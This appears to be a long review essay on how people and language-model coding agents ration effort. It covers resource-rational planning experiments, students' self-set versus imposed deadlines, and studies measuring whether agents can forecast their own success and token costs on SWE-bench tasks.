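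People seem to think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 published studies in which participants repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, someone who always guesses that outcome will be right 70% of the time. Many people guess it on only about 70% of trials, so they are right just 58% of the time. They would guess this way if they drew one sample before each guess. The more money participants could gain by always guessing the likelier outcome, the closer they came to doing so. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples (both on logarithmic scales) was 0.61. The studies came from different laboratories, so something other than the stakes may explain part of the correlation.

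Relying on one sample is a bad policy when a rare outcome would be a disaster. In Russian roulette, someone who did so would see an empty chamber five times out of six and pull the trigger. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may guard against this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. They also limit their claim to choices based on what is likely to be true. People seem to draw on much more information when they judge how likely something is or control their movements.

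### Paying to look ahead

Researchers can't see the samples people imagine, so they have to infer the number from people's answers. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, made the steps of planning visible by turning them into mouse clicks. Participants chose a three-move route for a spider through a web. Each of the 16 locations hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a location revealed its value, but participants then had to wait three seconds before clicking again. They could stop clicking and start moving at any time, and every two points earned them a cent.

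The clicks form a metalevel decision process of the kind described earlier, with more than four billion possible states of knowledge. A computer can still solve it exactly to find the best place to click and the best time to stop for any cost per click.

The first experiment had 95 participants, who each planned 25 routes. On average, they earned 4.94 points more per route than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks. Their average score was therefore about five sixths of the way from that of random clicking to that of the best strategy.

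The ideal planner stops mainly when one route has a clear lead over the next best, because further clicks are then unlikely to change the choice. When the lead grew by one standard deviation, the ideal planner's odds of stopping rose about a hundredfold, but participants' odds rose only about fivefold. Participants therefore sometimes kept clicking when the choice was already clear, or stopped while two routes were still close. The value of the best route itself had a smaller effect on stopping, which was similar for participants and the ideal planner.

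Callaway and colleagues also tested which model best predicted each participant's clicks on routes not used to fit the model. The ideal planner was the best predictor for 45 of the 95 participants. For another 41, it was some version of a simpler rule, which keeps exploring whichever route looks best so far. That rule scored almost as well as the ideal planner in this web, so most participants were using a strategy that was at least close to the best. The one-step rule earned less and predicted clicks poorly.

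Three more experiments changed the task:

- In the second, with 298 participants, large gains and losses could appear anywhere, only at the first stop on each route, or only at the last. Participants who faced large values at the first stop compared the first stops of several routes. Those who faced them at the last stop tended to follow one route to its end.
- In the third, 291 participants could click on locations in any order. When the largest values were at the ends of the routes, most people looked there first. When values were equally spread out, they looked at a location after the one leading to it 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal planner.
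- In the fourth, 93 participants planned a cheap road trip by typing the names of cities into a search box to see hotel prices. They again preferred to look at cities in the order in which a traveller would reach them.

Looking ahead in travel order took participants little effort, but the ideal planner doesn't favor that order. Callaway and colleagues added a preference for this order to all their models, which improved the predictions considerably. In seven of the eight settings across the four experiments, the ideal planner then predicted people's clicks better than any combination of the simple rules that earlier researchers had proposed.

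These conditions made it easier to plan well. The values stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them, and nothing unexpected happened after they chose a route. Participants also had practice and immediate feedback, which people often lack when they make important decisions.

### Teaching people a better strategy

The first experiment measured how well people used their clicks, but not whether they made the right number, because nobody knows exactly how much each participant valued three seconds. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) removed this uncertainty by charging participants one virtual dollar per click. Anyone who planned for less than seven seconds had to wait out the remaining time, so they gained nothing by rushing.

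In their version of the web, the first stop on each route could add or subtract up to $4, the second up to $8, and the last either $24 or $48. The best strategy is to look at the last stops first and stop looking as soon as one shows a gain of $48. The two earlier stops can reduce that route's total by at most $12, to $36, and a route that ends in $24 can't be worth more than $36. Only another route ending in $48 could be better, and looking for one costs more than it is likely to gain.

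A computer tutor taught this strategy by responding to every click during ten practice rounds. After a poor click, it showed which locations would have been better and made the participant wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. It did the same when someone stopped too early or carried on too long. A second group received similar feedback on their first move instead of their clicks, and a third received none. All 151 participants then planned 20 routes without help. On a scale where 0 is a random route and 100 is the best possible strategy, the averages were:

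- 94.4 with feedback on planning
- 73.5 with feedback on moves
- 77.0 with no feedback

The 77.0 measures fairly directly how well people ration their own planning when they know its price. After a little practice, they got about three quarters of what they could have gained by planning.

The improvement came mostly from where people looked. Of those given feedback on their planning, 98% looked at a last stop first, compared with 66% of those without it, and this difference accounted for the whole effect on their scores. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people can learn when to stop. A later experiment tests this more directly, because it used a web with no obvious pattern, where the best strategy has a complicated stopping rule. The tutor raised the average score from 59.0 to 77.2, but only 17% of routes showed a sophisticated strategy similar to the best one, up from 0.6%.

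What people learned carried over to similar problems. Participants who had trained on three-step routes scored 74.6 on five-step routes where each click cost $3, while those who had practised without feedback scored 57.5. In another experiment, which tested participants a day later, the scores were 81.2 and 57.6. The benefit was much smaller on the road trip, which looked different from the training task. The trained group scored 52.2 and the group without feedback 43.9, and the trained group's lead over people who had received feedback on their moves was too small to rule out chance.

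In a test of what made the tutor work, neither waiting penalties nor explanations made a clear difference alone, but together they raised the average from 75.8 to 87.5.

Larger problems are harder to teach because the computer first has to find a good strategy, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) made the search manageable by splitting it into choosing a destination and then planning the way there. People who watched demonstrations of the resulting strategies got better at planning up to eight steps ahead, which no earlier method had achieved.

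### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that researchers can choose the costs after seeing the results. If one person clicks three times and another twelve, researchers can describe both as ideal planners by assuming a higher cost per click for the first. Callaway and colleagues did fit a separate cost for each participant in the planning experiments. At participants' average earnings of about $10 an hour, three seconds were worth almost 2 points, but someone who was bored or in a hurry might have valued that time quite differently.

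Part of the answer is that the same cost must predict which locations a person clicks on, in what order, and when they stop, on routes that weren't used to fit it. A random or one-step planner with its own fitted settings did far worse. The training experiments provide a better answer because they charged a known price per click.

The preference for looking ahead in travel order is harder to defend. Without it, the ideal planner matched people's behavior on the road trip less well than a simple rule did. Callaway and colleagues suggest that thinking about a plan out of order takes extra mental effort. This is plausible, but they added the extra effort to the model because people departed from the original version. The fifth step of the method encourages this kind of revision. Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to say how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach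 as a way to generate precise theories rather than a verdict on human rationality. A good fit after several rounds of revision is weak evidence that people think optimally until the revised model correctly predicts something new.

Another objection is that people may just follow habits that have worked before. In a follow-up to the training experiments, participants kept using the strategy they had learned in a setting where it was not especially effective. This is compatible with Lieder and Griffiths's view, since they expect most good strategies to come from past learning. But it limits what the planning experiments show, because each participant in the second and third experiments saw only one kind of web and practised on it first. Their strategies suited that web, but this does not show that they could have switched strategies from one route to the next. An agent needs to be able to do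 that if its tasks vary widely and it has to set its own limits.

Acting like an ideal planner also doesn't mean doing the same calculations. No participant could have worked through four billion states, and Callaway and colleagues do not claim to know how people come so close to ideal planning. The one-step rule, the most obvious shortcut, fitted people's behaviour badly.

Averages add to the difficulty because a group's average can look ideal when none of its members are. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei made this point in 2008 about predictions like the one for the cake. They showed that a simple rule could explain the data if each person drew on about two samples, and they considered this a different theory from ideal reasoning. Vul and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner would also draw only a few samples if drawing more took time away from other decisions. Both theories predict the same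 answers to the cake question, but they differ on whether people should draw more samples when the stakes rise, so the 25 guessing studies are useful evidence for Vul and colleagues.

Some errors don't seem to save effort. In *Can resources save rationality?*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues give the example of "anti-Bayesian" updating, in which people change their beliefs in the opposite direction from what the evidence supports. Limited time can explain why someone ignores evidence against a belief. It is much harder to see how it could make them more confident in the belief, since ignoring the evidence would have taken less effort and left them closer to the truth.

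### Where machines face the same limits

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that we should expect AI systems to share human habits of thought only where they face the same constraints. People each have one brain, a short life to learn in, and no way to copy what they know into another brain. A computer that can store the shortest solution to every position of a Rubik's cube never needs more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take about 50, because they use methods they can memorize and carry out in their heads, such as finishing one side first.

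People who are short of time can't add brainpower, whereas engineers often respond to a time limit by giving a program more computing power. Griffiths therefore sees the theory of rationing thought as especially valuable for understanding people. It also applies to AI systems that have to respond quickly, for instance in driving or health care.

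## Experiments on people: limits they set against limits set for them

In the planning experiments, people rationed their own thinking fairly well after practice, but nobody tested whether a limit set by someone else would have served them better. Other researchers have made that comparison with students, giving some a fixed study time or fixed deadlines and letting others choose their own.

### Reading for seven minutes, or until it seems enough

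Ackerman and Goldsmith (2011), in *Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning*, asked Israeli undergraduates to study six texts of 1,000 to 1,200 words. Half the students read on a computer screen and half on paper. After each text, they predicted their score on a multiple-choice test and then took it. In the first experiment, 70 students had exactly seven minutes per text. In the second, 74 students decided for themselves when to stop, within a loose overall limit of 90 minutes.

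| Condition | Minutes per text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, screen | 7 | 71% | 61% |
| Fixed time, paper | 7 | 66% | 61% |
| Self-paced, screen | 9.1 | 74% | 63% |
| Self-paced, paper | 10.0 | 75% | 72% |

When given seven minutes, students learned as much from a screen as from paper, so the screen itself didn't slow their learning. Screen readers fell behind only when they controlled their own time. Both self-paced groups stopped when they expected to score about 75%, which suggests they had the same target. Paper readers nearly reached it, while screen readers fell about 10 points short of their predictions. Ackerman and Goldsmith attribute the gap to poor self-monitoring, because overconfident students think they have reached their target and stop too soon.

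Stopping too soon probably explains only part of why screen readers gained so little from setting their own time. Self-paced paper readers took three minutes longer than those with a fixed time and scored 12 points more. At that rate, the screen readers' two extra minutes should have added about 8 points, but they added only 2. Screen readers may also have used the time badly. Half of the self-paced students estimated their score every three minutes. Someone who reads until the estimate is high enough will stop at the highest estimate so far. Paper readers stopped at their highest estimate for 98% of texts, and screen readers for 79%.

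The experiments don't show that a fixed time is better. Self-paced students scored higher than the others, but they also studied for longer, and Ackerman and Goldsmith had deliberately chosen a fixed time that would cut most students short. A fair test would give both groups the same average time. The pattern also doesn't hold for all screen readers. In *Taking reading comprehension exams on screen or on paper?*, Ackerman and Lauterman found the reverse among undergraduates with only a moderate preference for paper. Screen readers did worse than paper readers under time pressure and equally well when they set their own pace.

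### Deadlines that people choose

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports experiments on whether people can overcome procrastination by setting their own deadlines. The first involved 99 professionals in two sections of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Everyone had to write three short papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other chose their own at the start, and could have chosen the last day of the course for all three papers. Only 27% did so, and the rest committed to at least one earlier deadline, apparently because they expected to put the work off.

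The section with imposed deadlines still got better grades, averaging 88.8 on the papers and 86 on a final project, compared with 85.7 and 77 in the other section. But Ariely and Wertenbroch assigned whole sections to the two conditions, so some other difference between the sections may have contributed.

Their second experiment assigned 60 students at random. Each student had three weeks to proofread three dull, meaningless texts, which contained 100 planted errors each. Students earned 10 cents per error found and lost $1 per day of delay. These were the averages, mostly from Ariely and Wertenbroch's working paper of 2001:

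| Deadlines | Errors found | Days late | Pay | Minutes of work reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text due each week | 136.1 | 0.5 | $13.20 | 84 |
| Chosen by the student | 103.5 | 6.5 | $3.80 | 70 |
| All texts due at the end | 69.6 | 12 | −$5.00 | 51 |

Self-set deadlines seemed to help, but less than imposed ones. The schedule appeared to matter more than who set it. Ten students spaced their own deadlines roughly evenly. When Ariely and Wertenbroch compared only these ten with the group given weekly deadlines, the difference in the number of errors found shrank by 79%. Those ten may also have been better organized than the rest.

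The result became famous, but Hyndman and Bisin did not reproduce it when they repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants (*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, 2025). The type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or pay. A nearly identical run with 120 participants a year earlier had given the same result. *Psychological Science*, which published the original, published the replication in 2026.

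For their replication, Hyndman and Bisin wrote new instructions because they could not obtain the originals, moved the task online, and doubled the pay and the penalties. Only about four in ten participants submitted all three texts, whereas Ariely and Wertenbroch did not report that anyone dropped out. However, Hyndman and Bisin planned for a sample large enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. They also noticed that many students in the original study should have ended up owing money under its stated payment rule, yet Ariely did not recall ever having to deal with this.

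### When deadlines do harm

Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found signs that deadlines can reduce how much people complete. New York University students had two weeks to put three lists of meaningless words in alphabetical order, at home and at any time they liked. Each list earned $15 only if it was correct and on time. Students with no deadline before the end completed 47% of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines completed 41%, and those who could set their own completed 37%. Only the gap between 47% and 37% was statistically significant. When students had one week to do a single list, those who could set a deadline completed it more often than those who couldn't, 57% against 46%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

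Hyndman and Bisin also describe a 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, who offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked. When they had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, only about 40% succeeded.

Missing a deadline was much more serious in these two experiments than in the proofreading task, where late work only reduced the pay. A student who had a bad week could not make up for it later. Deadlines also changed when people worked, though not always usefully. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, students with early deadlines started sooner but left less time before the deadline. Those who began a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50% chance of finishing the list, compared with at least 70% for those who began a week or more ahead.

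These studies provide little evidence that imposed deadlines generally work better than self-set ones. They show that many people want to set binding deadlines for themselves. In the replication, 93% of those who could set early deadlines for the first two texts did so, with no measurable benefit.

### Forecasts of one's own progress

Before starting, the students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment estimated their chances of finishing everything at 83% to 91%, depending on the group. This is an example of the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 term for the belief that one's own project will go as planned even though most similar projects have run late.

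Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses, and when they would submit them if everything went as badly as it could. The 33 who finished before the records ended had forecast an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. Only 30% of all 37 students met their forecast. The worst-case forecasts averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students met those.

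A hard limit based on such forecasts would have cut off most of the theses. But the forecasts were still very informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, and adding three weeks to every forecast would have made them about right on average. If finishing dates measured how much work each thesis needed, rescaled forecasts this good would capture about 59% of the gain from perfect knowledge in the pricing model described earlier.

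Forecasts for everyday work were less informative. Students expected to finish school assignments in 5.8 days but took 10.7. The correlation between forecast and actual times was only 0.36, which would capture about 13% of the gain. Students were on average 74% sure of meeting their forecasts, but only 37% did.

Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made a forecast, to see where the optimism came from. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, and only 7% were about how earlier projects had gone. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect relevant past experiences with the new forecast. Asking for worst-case forecasts helped much less. For theses, these forecasts were less biased than the ordinary ones, but they missed the actual date by just as much on average, about 23 days.

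When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict other people's finishing times, the observers relied more on past performance than people predicting their own times did, and they overestimated how long the work would take. A limit set by someone else may therefore be too generous, which does less harm than a limit that is too tight if the person is free to finish early.

Rewards can also affect forecasts. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, argue that the pleasure of expecting a task to be easy outweighs the harm from planning badly. In their model, people choose deadlines that constrain them but still leave too much work until late. In existing experiments, they find that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces their optimism, while paying them to finish quickly increases it.

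### Settling for less as time passes

People's standards also change while they work. After a long effort, they often give answers they have little confidence in. An older theory holds that people stop working on a problem once their confidence reaches a target set in advance, which should leave them as confident in slow answers as in quick ones. *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (Ackerman, 2014) explains the low confidence by proposing that the target falls as they work. A student might insist on being 80% sure in the first minute but accept 50% after five. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* (Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov) applied the model to web searches as well as problem solving.

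A falling standard can be reasonable, as Frazier and Yu's result about deadlines shows. Even without a deadline, a long struggle is evidence that a problem is hard and that more effort may achieve little. But someone who receives only the answer can't tell which standard it met, because a confident answer after one minute may look the same as a resigned guess after ten.

Being allowed to give up can prevent some of those guesses. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, adds this option to the model. In the extended model, people answer when they are confident enough for the time they have spent, give up when success looks too unlikely, and stop in any case at a time limit. Giving up early on a hopeless problem saves time for problems they can solve.

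### Which limit would help

These experiments suggest three reasons people might use their time badly, and each calls for a different remedy. They may misjudge their progress, they may lack self-control, or their work may expand to fill the time available.

People who misjudge their progress need better information. A practice test would have shown the overconfident screen readers that they weren't ready to stop, while a cap on their reading time could only have made things worse. People who underestimate how long a project will take can correct their forecast by looking at how long their past projects took.

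Deadlines with penalties might help people who know what they should do but keep putting it off, and those who understand their own weakness could set the deadlines themselves. But it is easy to mistake misjudgement for weak self-control. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment with three lists, 95 students completed none, but 67 of them had submitted at least one list with mistakes in it, so they had tried and failed. For the version with one list, Bisin and Hyndman estimated that the more impulsive students discounted future rewards by 77% compared with immediate ones when the estimate was based on when students finished, but by only 38% when it was based on when they first tried.

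If work expands to fill the time available, a tighter limit would save time without making the result worse. Some of Buehler and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Students with assignments due in 13 days expected to take 6 and took 11, and their finishing times closely tracked their deadlines, but they may have started late. Other results don't fit it. The proofreaders whose texts were all due at the end reported the least work, and Ackerman and Goldsmith's self-paced readers typically finished in about 77 of their 90 minutes. None of these experiments directly tested whether work expands, but they offer little evidence that it does.

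### From students to software

The evidence about self-control is the least relevant to software agents, because a coding agent starts when someone runs it and doesn't put off dull work. Deadlines also restrict when people work, not how much they do. A student whose text is due on Friday can still spend ten hours on it, but an agent capped at 50,000 tokens cannot do more work by starting earlier. The reading experiments are a closer match because they limited the amount of study. Agents could also misjudge their progress, but only tests of language models can show whether they overestimate it, as people do.

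The tasks also gave people little reason to vary their effort. The proofreading texts were practically interchangeable, and so were the word lists. Ackerman and Goldsmith's students could barely predict which texts they would do better on, probably because the texts were about equally difficult. The experiments therefore don't show how well people set their own limits when tasks vary as widely as software bugs do.

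## Measurements: can language-model agents forecast their success and cost?

A coding agent that sets its own limits has to judge each bug separately. Researchers measure how well agents do this by asking an agent for a forecast, letting it do the work, and comparing the forecast with the result. Most of these studies use coding tasks because automatic tests can check whether a run succeeded.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between December 2025 and May 2026, and agents were too optimistic in all four. For deciding who should set the limits, the results on discrimination (how well agents' forecasts separate the tasks they will complete from those they will fail) matter more, because someone else can correct a consistent bias.

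### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave 1,140 short Python problems to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They warned each model that failure could have serious consequences, then asked for the probability that it would solve each problem in one attempt. The models attempted the problems separately from forecasting. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that could think at length might solve the problem before making its forecast.

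Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, but most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at this prediction, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models were also worse at it than several of the other models, so coding skill is a poor guide to how well a model predicts which problems it will solve.

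### Acting on a wrong forecast

An agent's forecasts affect how much it computes only if it acts on them. To test whether models do so, Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of nine coding contracts. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and the model could decline any contract. The problems came from two groups, 271 that every model tested at the time had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Each model faced all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems across the nine contracts. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every one, while a perfect judge would average 50 cents per contract.

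The models could look back at their earlier contracts and results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, the right share, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but its forecasts stayed much the same and it got no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Even after repeated failures, no model's average forecast fell to the true rate of 50%.

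The models' decisions followed from their forecasts. For each model and each level of earnings so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a forecast chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and the models rarely departed from this threshold. Their choices were roughly rational for someone who dislikes risk and believes the forecasts. The problem was that the forecasts were inaccurate. A model that gives itself an 80% chance on a contract expects to gain 60 cents, but if its true chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average.

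This suggests that better forecasts would lead to better decisions about when to stop. But the models had to write their forecast and decision on the same line, which may have made the two more consistent than they would be in ordinary work. The contracts may also have been unusually easy to judge, since they left out every problem that some models could solve and others couldn't.

### Confidence during a run

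If agents learn about a task as they work on it, their forecasts should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per bug, which was usually plenty. After every call, the model estimated its chance of fixing the bug. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than a successful fix.

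Only four of the ten models discriminated between success and failure significantly better after submitting their fix than after the first tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on bugs they would go on to fix, which improved their discrimination at first. It then rose slowly on the other bugs too, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that didn't.

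Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related collection where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model forecast whether it would succeed. The second agent made one forecast before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it, and others from the record of a partly finished run and from the finished patch.

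| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs actually fixed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After searching the patch for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

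Confidence fell during the run by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop doesn't show that an agent had learned a bug was hard. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, so a rule that halted its runs after a steep drop would have tended to halt those that were going to succeed. Gemini's forecasts did become better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. GPT's AUROC stayed near 0.53, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

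Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other, perhaps because the models that grew more confident were assessing their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh agent read another agent's record and look for signs of confusion. The studies also used different models and bugs. In both, a change in confidence was usually a poor predictor of the run's outcome.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures when they forecast before starting work than when they could see the finished patch. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from how hard the bug is. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from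 0.50 to 0.75, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Looking for bugs before judging

The last row of the table shows the results when the second agent was told to look for faults in the patch before estimating its chance of being correct. One patch that failed was a one-line addition to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer thought it was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

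For GPT, bug-hunting lowered the forecasts almost equally for correct patches (11 points) and incorrect ones (12 points). Anyone with a record of past forecasts could have made that correction without another review. A standard recalibration formula reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 points for bug-hunting. But since GPT's ordinary forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, most of the recalibrated ones were probably close to the 35% average. They would be well calibrated but of little help in choosing which patches to keep working on.

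Bug-hunting may have helped the other two models tell incorrect patches from correct ones. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on incorrect patches and 8 on correct ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bug-hunting also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents per patch.

A second opinion from another company's model is a weak safeguard because the models tended to make the same mistake. When they forecast before starting work, all three agents agreed in 87% of cases on whether a bug would be fixed. They nearly always agreed that it would be, and only 13% of the shared forecasts were right.

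### How much the cost of a task varies

An agent that misjudges its chance of success might still estimate well how much computation a task takes. Bai and colleagues studied this with eight models, each attempting 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs four times. On average over these runs, the bug that took the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that took the fewest, so no single limit would suit every bug.

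Token use also varied when the same model tried the same bug again. The largest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and at the extreme, runs on the same bug differed by a factor of 30. Some of this variation depends on which ideas the agent happens to try first, and no forecast made beforehand could predict it.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a bug by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. When they ranked runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell for the runs with the most tokens. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often. This doesn't prove that stopping those runs earlier would have been harmless, since a run may be expensive because the agent met a difficulty that it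 later overcame.

The 100 bugs that no model could fix provide clearer evidence of stopping too late. An agent that could recognize such a bug would use fewer tokens on it, but the models generally used more on these than on the 230 bugs that they all fixed. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2.

People who set limits from a bug's description also have trouble predicting how many tokens an agent will need. Software experts estimated how long each bug would take a professional to fix, and their estimates were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

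*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found by accident that a low limit can stop runs that would have succeeded. The study measured how the wording of a task affects its cost, and at first limited every run to 60 rounds. This cut off 112 runs, mostly ones with short task descriptions, which take more rounds. With a limit of 120, 108 of the 112 finished successfully.

### Forecasting tokens

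Bai and colleagues let each agent explore the code and run existing tests, then asked it to predict how many tokens a full fix would take. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens, which make up most of the cost, were usually harder to predict.

Every model's forecasts were too low, especially for input tokens. One possible reason is that the forecasts don't account for how quickly input tokens add up as an agent rereads its own record.

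In the pricing model described earlier, forecasts with a correlation of 0.39 would capture about 15% of the gain from perfect knowledge if their bias were corrected. That is close to the 13% for students predicting when they would finish school assignments, and far below the 59% for theses.

But this calculation wrongly equates the tokens an agent used with the tokens the task needed. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that it will use 3 million tokens on a bug, but uses most of them to edit the same file repeatedly. The bug may have needed only 500,000 tokens, or the agent may have had no chance of fixing it and should have stopped at once. The 15% is therefore only a rough guide to how well agents would ration their own computation.

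The forecasts also depended on the prompt, which included a worked example. Without the example, most models did not follow the instructions consistently. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by even more, and their correlations were between 0.12 and 0.21. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.21 would capture only about 4% of the possible gain.

Forecasting can take a lot of computation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to predict the cost of a fix as to make one. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on the prediction as on the fix, and GPT-5.2 used under 6% as many. An agent that uses a third as many tokens on a weak forecast as on the task could easily lose more than it gains.

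A trial run seems to predict cost far better than a look at the code. Smékal ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five bugs, using 12 versions of each task description and three levels of reasoning effort. Smékal then used four of the bugs to fit a simple formula for which combinations of description and effort tend to be expensive. With one run on the fifth bug, which cost about 11 cents, the formula's predictions for other runs had a correlation of 0.72 with their actual costs. Without that run, the correlation was 0.08.

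So the cost of a task is partly predictable, even though agents are bad at predicting it from the code. However, this evidence comes from only five bugs, and a trial run usually fixes the bug, leaving nothing to forecast. The method is most useful to someone who plans to run similar work many times or wants to compare settings.

### Updating a range as the work goes on

Lin and colleagues used a method they call progressive interval estimation. After each round, the agent gives a lower and an upper bound on the tokens it still needs, or answers that finishing within the limit is impossible. The bounds show how unsure the agent is, which a single figure can't do, and repeating the forecast lets the agent account for what it has discovered since the start.

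They first recorded complete runs without asking for any forecasts, because answering would have used tokens and changed the totals. Then they showed the same model the record up to each round and asked what remained. If a run succeeded and really needed $R$ more tokens, a range from $L$ to $H$ scored

$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

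An answer of "impossible" on such a run also scored 0. If 10,000 tokens remain, a range of 9,000 to 12,000 scores 0.7. A range of 6,000 to 9,000 scores 0 because it misses the right figure. A range of 5,000 to 16,000 contains the right figure but also scores 0 because it is too wide.

This scoring penalizes an agent for reporting real uncertainty. If fixing a bug is equally likely to take another 5,000 or 10,000 tokens, a range that includes both figures scores 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other. The prompt asked for ranges as tight as possible but didn't specify how often they should contain the true figure.

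Five models made these forecasts for four kinds of task: solving Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required web-style searches, fixing SWE-bench bugs, and managing a simulated business's money, time and warehouse space. On the SWE-bench bugs, the ranges contained the true figure 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and under 7% for Qwen3-235B. Narrow ranges may explain some of the misses, but they don't explain why the true figure was above the range more often than below it for every model on every kind of task.

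The models that did best at a task were not always the best forecasters. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecasting, but it is unclear which kind of forecast they mean. In their introduction they use the figure for the accuracy of the ranges, and in a later passage they use it for the yes-or-no forecasts of whether the task could still succeed. They also give the same figure for the relation between those two kinds of forecast.

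Agents used some of what they saw during a run. In the warehouse simulation, their estimates of the space they would need were usually better than a straight-line projection from the space used so far, but for money the projection was often just as good.

### Stopping on the agent's own alarm

Agents were slow to predict failure. On runs that would fail, the models still answered that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most changed their answer only in the last fifth of the run.

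Some predictions of failure came early enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having software halt each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The totals don't show the large differences between tasks. In this table, a false alarm is an answer of "impossible" during a run that later succeeded.

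| Model | Saved on failed runs, all tasks | Saved, fixing bugs | Saved, warehouse | False alarms, warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 20% | 91% | 13.8% |
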